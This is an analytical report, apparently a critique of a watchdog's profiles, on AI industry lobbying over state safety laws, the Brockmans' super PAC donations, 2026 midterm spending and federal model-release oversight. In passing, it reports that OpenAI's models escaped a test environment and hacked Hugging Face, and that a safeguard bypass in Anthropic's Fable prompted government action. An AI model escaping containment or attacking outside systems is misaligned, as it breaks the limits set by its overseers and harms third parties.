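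A Senate draft from September went further. It would override state laws, but also give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft differs greatly from the proposal a16z published in December 2025, which Birnbaum and Seddiq describe as limited disclosure plus penalties for people who misuse AI. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in September.

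### How "reverse federalism" works

While Congress argued, Lehane turned to the states. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, he said he wanted big states to "mirror each other to de facto create a national standard". No state can impose its laws on another, but a company that sells the same model everywhere has to obey the rules of every large market it serves. If those rules match, it can follow them all at once. Lehane calls this "reverse federalism" because the national standard starts in the states.

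Lehane told Politico that he had copied the plan from data privacy, where technology lobbyists won nearly identical laws in many states while Congress failed to pass one. Privacy advocates consider those laws too favorable to the industry, partly because they did not let people sue over violations. Lehane said the AI laws would be stronger, and that visible government oversight would help restore public confidence in AI.

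In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Lehane asks states to agree on a documented safety framework with published risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He wants them to leave national security and highly technical testing to federal experts, but accepts that they should keep making their own rules on children, electricity and the environment. He also warns against "policy creep", his term for states adding their own requirements.

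### SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first of the three laws. It aims to prevent a "catastrophic risk", which The New Republic summarizes as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill, which the legislature passed in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it.

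| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act after the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Must publish | Must publish, with redactions | Must publish |
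| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The missing ban matters more than the lower fines. Even a $30 million fine would have been about 0.2% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. The ban would have given the state a reason to sue over a dangerous release even if the developer had completed all the required paperwork. Without it, the law mostly requires companies to publish a safety plan, follow it and report what goes wrong.

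Lapowsky describes Hochul's version of the New York law as a dramatic rewrite that made it substantially similar to California's SB 53. New York did keep its shorter deadline for incident reports, and it added an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. Lehane praised Hochul for harmonizing the two laws, and in *AI raises the stakes for national security* (2026), an opinion piece for Fox News, he called both "landmark" legislation.

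Illinois's SB 315 has the same disclosure and reporting duties for developers of advanced AI, and adds mandatory audits by outside firms. According to Politico, the laws OpenAI favors create little new liability for catastrophic harm. Clarke writes only that the Illinois law "emulates the language of the other two". Clarke should have mentioned the audits, because they are the main difference between SB 315 and the earlier laws and count against the charge that OpenAI supports only the weakest version available.

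### Who lobbied, and for what

OpenAI reported spending over $300,000 on lobbying in California in the 2025–2026 legislative cycle and nearly $140,000 in New York in 2025. It hired a lobbying firm in Illinois but had reported no spending there by July 2026. Its federal lobbying spending rose from just under $1.8 million in 2024 to nearly $3 million in 2025.

The Revolving Door Project lists a16z's payments to outside lobbyists, including $360,000 in California since 2025 for work against SB 53 and several other AI bills, and $50,000 in New York for work on the RAISE Act. The firm also helped found the American Innovators Network, which spent over $350,000 opposing AI safety legislation in New York, according to Birnbaum and Seddiq. The network's spending there was more than double OpenAI's, although the two figures may not cover the same period.

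These are small amounts for such large companies, and they don't measure influence very well. Lehane told Politico that he and his colleagues were especially successful with governors, who worried about losing their states' share of the AI economy. A governor who can veto a bill can also demand changes to it, which is how the RAISE Act lost its ban. Newsom's spokesperson denied that OpenAI had special access and said the governor's decisions "are not engineered by any one stakeholder".

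a16z wanted a different result from OpenAI in New York. Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reports that a16z and the startup investor Y Combinator backed a campaign for a veto. Before that, Alex Bores, the bill's lead sponsor in the Assembly, had asked a16z how to define a small developer, so that the strictest rules would spare startups. Birnbaum and Seddiq report that a16z suggested any company with up to $50 billion in annual revenue from AI products. OpenAI would have counted as small by that standard, with plenty of room to grow.

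In November 2025, Andreessen wrote that "a 50-state patchwork is a startup killer". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides*, an opinion article, also objects to the cost of following dozens of different standards. This is a reasonable worry about laws like Colorado's, which applied to ordinary businesses that use AI, but a poor argument against SB 53 or the final RAISE Act, because hardly any startup has $500 million in revenue and trains frontier models.

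OpenAI endorsed SB 315 in May 2026. Build American AI, an affiliate of Leading the Future, also supported the bill, while the American Innovators Network criticized it. Since a16z funds both groups, the journalist Ian Krietzberg concluded that the firm was hedging. But Greg Brockman also funds Leading the Future, so Build American AI may instead have been closer to OpenAI's view. The groups' public positions aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

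### Weaker laws or a common standard

Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, accuses OpenAI of consistently working to weaken the state laws. He told Politico that the company had lobbied against SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, and then pushed to water down SB 53 and the RAISE Act. While Calvin was working on SB 53, a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI for his communications with Musk, including any about the bill. OpenAI described the subpoenas as a routine part of its litigation with Musk and told Lapowsky that its legal team, not Lehane, was in charge of them.

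The changes to the RAISE Act and the order of events both support Calvin's account. Lehane adopted the state plan only after the industry had failed to get preemption from Congress. He also told Axios, in *Reimagining government + business + AI*, that AI companies need light regulation, according to the outlet's summary of the interview. OpenAI is known to want a common standard that keeps regulation light.

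The argument for OpenAI's approach depends on what would have happened without it. Newsom vetoed the strict California bill and signed the milder one. a16z and others were pressing Hochul to veto the RAISE Act, so the alternative to a diluted law may have been no law. Lehane argues that states as inclined to regulate as California were always going to pass some law, and that OpenAI could influence only what kind. If he is right, the lobbying weakened the rules, but companies must now publish safety plans and report incidents, which no federal law requires.

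Illinois is the best evidence that OpenAI was not just seeking the weakest possible law. Calvin had expected the company to demand a law that copied those of California and New York, without audits. He told Politico that he was pleasantly surprised, and that Illinois looked like "a deliberate reset" after a "reactive and haphazard" period. In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, including one on independent risk assessments and another on standards for AI auditors, according to Forkast (2026). By then OpenAI's own models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, so the company also had reason to repair its reputation.

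Anthropic has a different plan for the states, which Terms.Law (2026) describes as a "ratchet". California's SB 53 is the minimum, and each new state law is stricter than the last. Anthropic was the only major AI lab to endorse SB 53 in 2025. In Massachusetts it supported a proposal to require leading developers to hire independent evaluators of catastrophic risk, a requirement the state's attorney general would enforce. Lehane's warning about "policy creep" suggests that he would rather states stopped near the level of Illinois.

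That difference would matter most if Congress passed a preemption law. Lehane wants Congress to build the state laws into a national standard, and he called the Obernolte–Trahan draft "a productive step forward". Such a law could extend audits and incident reports to the whole country, including states that would never have required them. It could also stop New York from restoring the ban it dropped in 2025.

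## Greg Brockman: money for elections

In 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports Trump, and another $25 million to Leading the Future, which backs candidates friendly to the AI industry. The gifts are well documented, but the Revolving Door Project's claim that they were meant to "purchase influence over tech policy" is harder to establish.

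### The gifts to MAGA Inc.

Greg and Anna Brockman each gave MAGA Inc. $12.5 million, according to the election records that Gizmodo cites. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc* reports that the money was part of $102 million the committee raised in the second half of 2025. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, dates the gift to January, but that is probably when the public learned of it, because the committee's filing for the second half of 2025 was due by 31 January 2026.

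The Brockmans' donation was the largest MAGA Inc. received in that half-year, ahead of $20 million from the crypto exchange Crypto.com, and five times what Sam Altman's company Tools for Humanity gave. But MAGA Inc. had raised $449.4 million by mid-October 2026, according to PaidForPolitics' *Who funds MAGA INC.?*, so the Brockmans supplied less than 6% of its money.

Brockman explained his political giving to Wired in early 2026. Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE*, a hostile article about the interview, reports that he sees himself as an apolitical technologist who wants AI to benefit everyone. He said he was spending more on politics because public opinion was turning against AI.

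That is a reasonable explanation for giving to Leading the Future, but a poor one for giving to MAGA Inc., which doesn't campaign for AI. The committee's largest expense in the 2026 congressional races was the $30.1 million it spent opposing James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, who won anyway. Brockman's remark at a White House event in September 2025, that "this administration has really embraced AI", suggests that he more likely wanted to support a president whose policies suited his company, and perhaps to stay on good terms with him. Forlini notes that many people saw the gift as an attempt to win Trump's favor.

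It's hard to find anything OpenAI got for the money. Trump had announced Stargate months before the gift. In July 2026 Brockman told reporters that OpenAI had needed to work "very closely" with the administration before releasing GPT-5.6, so the donation did not exempt the company from government scrutiny. Anthropic, which has funded the other side of this political fight, fared worse. The administration effectively forced Anthropic's Fable model off the market for most of June, but officials cited security reasons, and nothing connects the decision to anyone's donations.

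The Revolving Door Project also writes that Brockman played an "essential role" in the administration's embrace of AI, including its efforts on data centers and preemption. The profile lists the White House events he attended and OpenAI's lobbying totals, but gives no example of a decision he influenced. Its "State Level Action" section includes $2,700 he gave to a congressman's campaign in 2018, a federal donation unrelated to AI.

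### $25 million or $50 million

The Brockmans gave Leading the Future $25 million, as stated in the Revolving Door Project's profile of Lehane, not the $50 million stated in its profile of Brockman. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which uses Federal Election Commission (FEC) records, shows $12.5 million from each of them by 31 March 2026 and $75.54 million raised in total. These figures also support the Lehane profile's statement that the couple supplied about a third of the money.

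Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, explains that the $50 million was a pledge, with Leading the Future promising $25 million from the couple in each of 2025 and 2026. In February, the super PAC told The New York Times that the second half would arrive in the first quarter, but it didn't arrive in that quarter or the next. In June, Brockman told OpenAI's staff on Slack that the couple had given $25 million and did not intend to give more for now. He added that he felt terrible about how much of a distraction the super PAC had become.

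The Slack message did not become public until 30 September, so the Revolving Door Project could not have known about it in July. But the first-quarter records were already available and showed no second payment. The mistake may also have come from adding together the couple's gifts to the two committees, which total $50 million.

### How Leading the Future works

Leading the Future copies Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that Lehane helped create. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, is also a spokesman for Fairshake (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*). In 2024 Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California, and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. The method is to raise a very large sum, spend it against a few opponents and for many allies in both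 parties, and so discourage other politicians from opposing the group's interests.

The main committee raises the money and passes it to two others, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Each had received $10 million by the end of March 2026. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that each received another $10 million in the second quarter, which left the main committee with $31.5 million. Separate committees are useful because a Republican primary voter may not trust an ad from a group that also supports Democrats.

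Four people had supplied more than 99% of the money by the end of March. Marc Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz had given $25 million each, and the Brockmans had given $25 million together. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000. The Revolving Door Project is right to name Andreessen as a major funder, since he gave as much as both Brockmans combined.

The group's announced totals are much higher than those in its filings. At the start of 2026, the committee said it had $70 million in cash, according to NOTUS. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported that the filings showed $49.6 million for the super PAC and its affiliates. In April, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) said the network claimed to have raised more than $140 million, nearly twice what the main committee had reported.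 Some of the difference may have gone to Build American AI, the network's nonprofit arm, which doesn't have to disclose its donors. Some may be pledges, like the Brockmans' second $25 million, which a group can announce before it receives the money.

Some of the spending is also hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarizing an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this violates disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

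Its advertisements don't always mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one that promoted Chris Gober, a Republican in a Texas congressional primary, as a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior". Its closest reference to AI was a line about technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". American Mission spent about $372,000 to air it, and Gober won the nomination. In New York, the network attacked the Democrat Alex Bores over his former job at Palantir and the company's work for immigration enforcement. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir, backs Leading the Future.

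Political groups often choose whichever message works, which is legal. But a victory for one of these candidates is weak evidence of what voters think of AI policy, because the ads didn't discuss it.

### OpenAI's distance from the group

On 1 June 2026, OpenAI stated in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that it "does not direct the activities of LTF, or have visibility into their operations". It said it had given nothing to any super PAC or candidate, and that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity.

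The part about money matches the available records, which show gifts from the Brockmans and not from the company. The part about control is more doubtful. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Lehane was among those who advised on creating the super PAC, its two partisan arms and Build American AI. People in AI policy also believe that he picked Vlasto to help lead the super PAC. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked.

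OpenAI answered that Lehane "was consulted when the PAC was getting stood up" but has no current involvement. That is compatible with the June statement, which is in the present tense. But the statement disclosed only that the company's president gave money, not that its head of global affairs had helped to plan the organization. Clarke exaggerates by calling this one of Lehane's "first acts at OpenAI", since Lehane had run its global policy for a year by the time Leading the Future launched.

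Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer in May that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with the two leaders of Leading the Future. Leading the Future contradicted him, saying that it and its affiliates had never received money from OpenAI and that Vlasto and Zac Moffatt made every decision. OpenAI also contradicted him and said that the Brockmans had not donated to Build American AI either.

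Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. He said Leading the Future funds his group, so the Brockmans' money could have reached it indirectly without making any of the denials false. Outsiders can't check because the nonprofit keeps its donors secret. Leamer described funders having a say, which is less than directing the group. Brockman said in May that he disagreed with some of its spending decisions, according to The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Stan.

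OpenAI's staff were an important audience for the June statement. Employees had pressed Lehane about the super PAC at a tense meeting in May. Lovely (2026) reports in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed the post for them on the day it came out. Brockman's Slack message followed ten days later. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, says pressure from inside and outside the company made him stop giving. His own reference to the "distraction" for colleagues makes that easy to believe.

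### Who pays for the other side

Several committees are fighting over AI policy, and AI companies or their employees fund both sides. Leading the Future wants one national set of rules that overrides state laws. Its main opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and also has an arm for each party. According to the news article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the two agree on some subjects, such as protecting children online.

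| Group | Position on AI rules | Known funders | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | One national framework, overriding state laws | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Nearly $76 million raised by 30 June 2026 |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards | Anthropic (for its nonprofit), Dario Amodei, undisclosed donors | About $15 million spent for Bores alone |
| Guardrails Alliance | Stronger safeguards | OpenAI employees, among others | $741,777 raised by 30 June 2026 |
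| Innovation Council Action | Less regulation | Reportedly crypto and AI investors | About $100 million pledged |

Anthropic is the best-known supporter of Public First. KERA News (2026) reports that in February the company announced $20 million for a related nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic restricted the money to educating the public, so it can't pay for campaign ads. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money.

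That leaves most of the election money unexplained. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* reported in May that nobody had disclosed the source of the first $3.48 million spent by Public First's super PACs. A leader of the group said the nonprofit had received donations from employees of OpenAI and Google, but it doesn't publish a list of donors. Anthropic's restriction may also matter less than it sounds, since a group that gets $20 million for education can spend its other money on elections. The side that favors regulation has been less open about its funding than Leading the Future, whose largest donors are public.

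The Center for Political Accountability (2026) reports that the Guardrails Alliance hoped to raise $15 million for the 2026 elections, but by the end of June it had about a hundredth of what Leading the Future had raised. In July a group of OpenAI employees said they would contribute more than $200,000 to the alliance. OpenAI staff also gave about $220,000 directly to Bores and two other candidates. So Brockman doesn't speak for everyone at his company, though he gave far more than these employees did.

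The Next Web (2026) lists Elon Musk and the Winklevoss twins among the reported donors to Innovation Council Action. Its $100 million is a pledge, and Brockman's experience is a good reason to wait for the filings before relying on that figure.

The Revolving Door Project's list includes Brockman but nobody from Anthropic. The project objects to federal policy that favors the industry, and Anthropic mostly spends its money opposing that policy. But if the complaint is that AI executives use their fortunes to choose legislators, it also applies to Amodei, who spent a twenty-fifth as much as Brockman.

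### The campaign against Alex Bores

Both networks spent more on one Democratic primary in Manhattan than on any other race. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, was running for Congress in the 12th district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Its Democratic arm, Think Big, had spent a little over $15 million across ten House races by July, so more than half of that money went into this one. In June 2026 Bores took 35% of the vote and finished just over 4,000 votes behind Micah Lasher.

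Clarke correctly presents this as the "most high-profile case" of the super PAC's strategy, but doesn't mention that Bores had more AI money behind him than against him. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First spent about $15 million on his side. Sledge's analysis of FEC records gives a lower total of $21.3 million for both networks together, which would still leave about $13 million in support of Bores. If a dollar of advertising worked equally well for either side, the AI industry's feud helped him.

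Attack ads could be more effective than praise, especially against a candidate whom most voters didn't know. Bores would have won if slightly more than 2,000 of Lasher's voters had chosen him instead, and it's quite possible that $8.1 million of attacks changed that many minds. But Lasher had other advantages, above all the endorsement of Jerry Nadler, the district's longtime congressman. Bores might have lost even if there had been no attacks, or he might have done worse without the attention they brought him. He told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

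Even if the attacks defeated Bores, they didn't elect an opponent of regulation, because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. By June, Leading the Future had endorsed the RAISE Act, after spending millions against Bores, who sponsored it. The law was milder by then, but the endorsement still makes it hard to explain the campaign as a dispute over that bill.

A better explanation for the spending is that it was a warning to other candidates. Before the vote, Molly White, who tracks technology companies' political spending, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member of Congress was unlikely to have much effect on AI law. She thought a major aim was "sending a message to other candidates" who might take a side on regulation. It is almost impossible to measure whether anyone heeded the message, because a politician who decides to keep quiet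 about AI leaves no record of the decision. The message was also less frightening because another super PAC had shown that it would spend even more to defend someone like Bores.

### The November results

Democrats won control of Congress in November. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that super PACs favoring the AI industry struggled to turn their spending into victories. AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats during the cycle.

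Leading the Future spent only about $10 million on the general election, nearly half of it on the competitive Senate race in South Carolina. Its affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham, and MAGA Inc., the other committee the Brockmans had funded, added $828,000. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most of the network's other general election money went to safe seats.

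*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives a count of competitive races that looks even worse for the industry, but it combines AI with crypto. The side backed by the two industries had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by 4 November. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Crypto groups provided about $170 million of the $250 million in the title, including most of the money in the most expensive defeat, a $64 million effort to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate. The count therefore reflects Fairshake's results more than Leading the Future's.

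Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Stan, citing Fortune's tally of the closest races, notes that most of the Republicans backed by either AI network lost. Republicans who had Public First's help did badly too, so the national swing to the Democrats is a simpler explanation for the losses than opposition to AI money. The same day's ballot measures on data centers are better evidence of a backlash, because people voted on the issue directly. They rejected data centers in 40 of 41 measures.

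The wins are also hard to interpret. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) argues that crypto super PACs improve their records by giving small amounts to candidates who would have won anyway. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future may have spent on safe seats for the same reason. Sledge's sources offer another explanation, that the industry had realized how unpopular it was and didn't want to hurt its candidates in close races.

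Money spent on a safe seat can still be useful to the donor. The winner knows who helped and that the group could pay for an opponent next time. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the elections, enough to repeat its campaign against Bores twice. The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, so its members haven't yet voted on the national AI law that the group wants. In October, before the results were known, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

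## How far federal policy has followed the industry

The Revolving Door Project's central claim is that the government shares the tech industry's vision, and the record for 2025 mostly supports it. The industry asked for faster data center permits, chip sales abroad and pressure on state AI laws, and Trump delivered all three. In 2026 the two sides clashed over who decides when a powerful new model is safe to release. That summer, the administration that OpenAI's Greg Brockman had helped to fund was deciding when the company could release its models.

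### What changed after Mythos

Early in Trump's second term, his officials treated AI safety mainly as a pretext for regulation. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute, the government's center for testing AI models, as CAISI and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, by a columnist who discloses that their fiancé works at Anthropic, cites both remarks to show how much the officials' position had changed by May 2026.

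They moved because Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April, was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that officials considered it a national security risk. Anthropic gave a preview to about 50 companies, and the White House opposed its plan to add 70 more. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that some officials even talked publicly of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new drugs.

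### The order Trump postponed and then signed

Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May. The draft, published in full in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, was far milder than the talk of an FDA for AI. Most of it directed federal agencies to defend their own computers. One section directed officials to design a voluntary program for "covered frontier models", those with advanced hacking abilities. The head of the NSA would decide which models qualified, using classified tests. Developers could then give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", which they and the government would choose together. The draft also ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

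The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, with some executives already in the air. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg had all spoken to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that reviews would slow them down, and that a voluntary program could later become compulsory.

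The evidence about Sacks is stronger than that about Musk and Zuckerberg. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes an official who said Sacks had called the president "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed it". According to another account, Trump spoke to Musk and Zuckerberg on Thursday afternoon, after he had announced the postponement. If so, they could have helped to keep the order on hold, but not to stop the signing. Trump may not have needed much persuading. One of Axios's sources said he "just hates regulation", and Gizmodo mentions reports that he cancelled because the top chief executives could not attend.

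The industry was divided over the order. OpenAI supported it, according to Semafor, whose sources said Musk and the others succeeded because they had allies at the National Economic Council and in Vance's office. Musk's reported opposition is a little strange, because xAI had agreed to early government access only weeks before. If he did object, it was probably to a formal government role rather than to testing itself.

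Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June without a ceremony. It differs from the draft in only two important ways. The maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, and the commerce secretary joined the list of officials to consult. The order kept the classified tests, the NSA's power to decide and the clause against licensing. In its launch newsletter, the Revolving Door Project calls the order a "gutted version" with "softer requirements on AI firms", but the two texts do not support this description. "Requirements" is also the wrong word, since neither version required companies to submit anything.

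The shorter period was still a real concession. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, reports that some industry officials had asked to cut the period from 90 days to 14. It was cut to 30. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute pointed out that 90 days is a long time in this business, since there had recently been six model releases within three months. But Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and Vance's former counsel, thought Sacks had won the battle over timing and "lost the war", since Trump had signed "practically the same document". The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), likewise concluded that the draft's core structure had survived.

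Others read the same text very differently. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* says in its full title that "accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible, "still rule the roost". *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the order a "fairly major win" for the officials who worry about safety. Much of this disagreement is about what to compare the order with. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged Trump to make testing mandatory. The accelerationists did well compared with that request, but they lost compared with having no order at all, which Sacks seemed to have achieved in May.

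### The Pentagon and Anthropic

While other officials were working out how to handle Mythos, the Pentagon was trying to cut Anthropic out of government work altogether. It wanted to use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. When the company would not give way, the Pentagon labeled it a supply chain risk, the blacklisting that Dean Ball strongly criticized. In August 2026 a court ruled against the government over the blacklisting.

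The government never applied its own label consistently. Platformer describes one set of officials phasing out Anthropic's models over six months while another worked to give more agencies access to Mythos, the company's most powerful model. That expansion would have made no sense if Anthropic's software had really endangered the military. The label looks much more like punishment for the company's contract terms.

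This dispute counts against the claim that the government does what AI companies want. But it fits the other half of the Revolving Door Project's complaint, about AI "embedded everywhere", because the Pentagon wanted AI in places where its developer did not.

### Nineteen days without Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of its new model Mythos 5. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to both models. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because it could not easily tell which users were foreign. The models returned on 1 July.

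Lutnick, who a year earlier had promised to free innovators from safety standards, signed the letter. It was apparently prompted by a report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, about a way around the models' safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. Neither existed yet, and Trump's order, then ten days old, had given agencies until 1 August to design them.

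The legal basis was also doubtful. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls those rules a "strained fit" for Fable, partly because the answers a foreign user might get from a model do not exist yet. A Biden administration rule would have created an export category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which might have given Commerce a stronger legal basis. The Trump administration had rescinded that rule in May 2025.

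The action is also hard to reconcile with the administration's chip policy. For nearly three weeks, a company in London could not use Fable, while the administration was willing to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips to train competing models.

A real security concern may still have prompted the order. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a very critical article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, grants that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects that nobody outside the government can tell whether the action was legitimate, given how the Pentagon had treated Anthropic since February.

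### GPT-5.6 and the question of licensing

On 26 June, with Fable still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. OpenAI also said it did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad release.

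The twelve-day delay did OpenAI little harm. The precedent matters more, because the company waited for permission to sell a finished product under a program that was supposed to be voluntary and did not yet exist.

Adam Conner, who wrote the think tank's article, has made the fullest case that this amounts to licensing. He argues that the president now controls the standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. After what happened to Anthropic, no developer could treat a government request as optional. In *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal site Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) again calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and notes that outsiders still don't know which models it covers.

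People on the right made the same complaint. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank where Ball had worked, calls the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" presented as voluntary. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), citing Politico, reports that some in the industry longed for Biden-style regulation.

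"Licensing" describes GPT-5.6 better than it describes Fable, which the government blocked only after its release. A writer at Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit, since Congress has not authorized one and the order cites no law that does. So a company willing to go to court could probably release a model without asking, but it would risk weeks offline in the meantime, and OpenAI evidently preferred to wait.

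In May, when it seemed Trump would not sign the order, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that without it the government would deal with companies through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case. They borrowed Ball's description of that alternative as "opaque and essentially lawless". Trump then signed the order, but within four weeks his officials had made two such deals or demands anyway.

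The permanent program is not much clearer. The White House says it finished the framework on 1 August, but it has not published it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to learn what the framework contains, which companies take part and what legal authority it rests on (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Two weeks later the government released 132 pages, which Marcus considered a very partial answer (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). At the end of October the government refused to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

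Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large AI companies got to read the framework's rules, while open-source developers largely did not. It is unclear how much this hurts open-source developers, because Allen describes the framework as covering models whose developers keep their code private.

### What the companies asked for

On the main disputes of 2025 and 2026, four of the most influential tech companies wanted quite different things, and some of their requests were incompatible. The Revolving Door Project nevertheless writes about "the tech industry" as if it wanted one thing.

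| Company | Main requests | What the administration did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Federal rules that override state AI laws; a voluntary federal role in testing | Pressured the states; signed the testing order; delayed GPT-5.6 |
| Anthropic | Federal tests for security risks; tighter limits on chip exports; its own limits on military use | Signed the testing order; loosened chip exports; blacklisted the company; forced two models offline |
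| a16z | Federal rules that override state AI laws; limited disclosure; penalties for people who misuse AI | Pressured the states; told prosecutors to prioritize AI-assisted hacking; created a review that a16z had not proposed |
| Nvidia | Permission to sell advanced chips to China | Allowed sales of the H200 in return for 25% of the revenue |

Nvidia came closest to getting what it wanted from Washington. Anthropic did worst, but it eventually got some of the government testing it had requested for longer than most of its competitors.

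Semafor's sources said the White House had told OpenAI it could pursue its own state laws, despite Trump's order against such laws. If so, the administration was applying its preemption policy unevenly, since it went to court against the Colorado law that xAI opposed.

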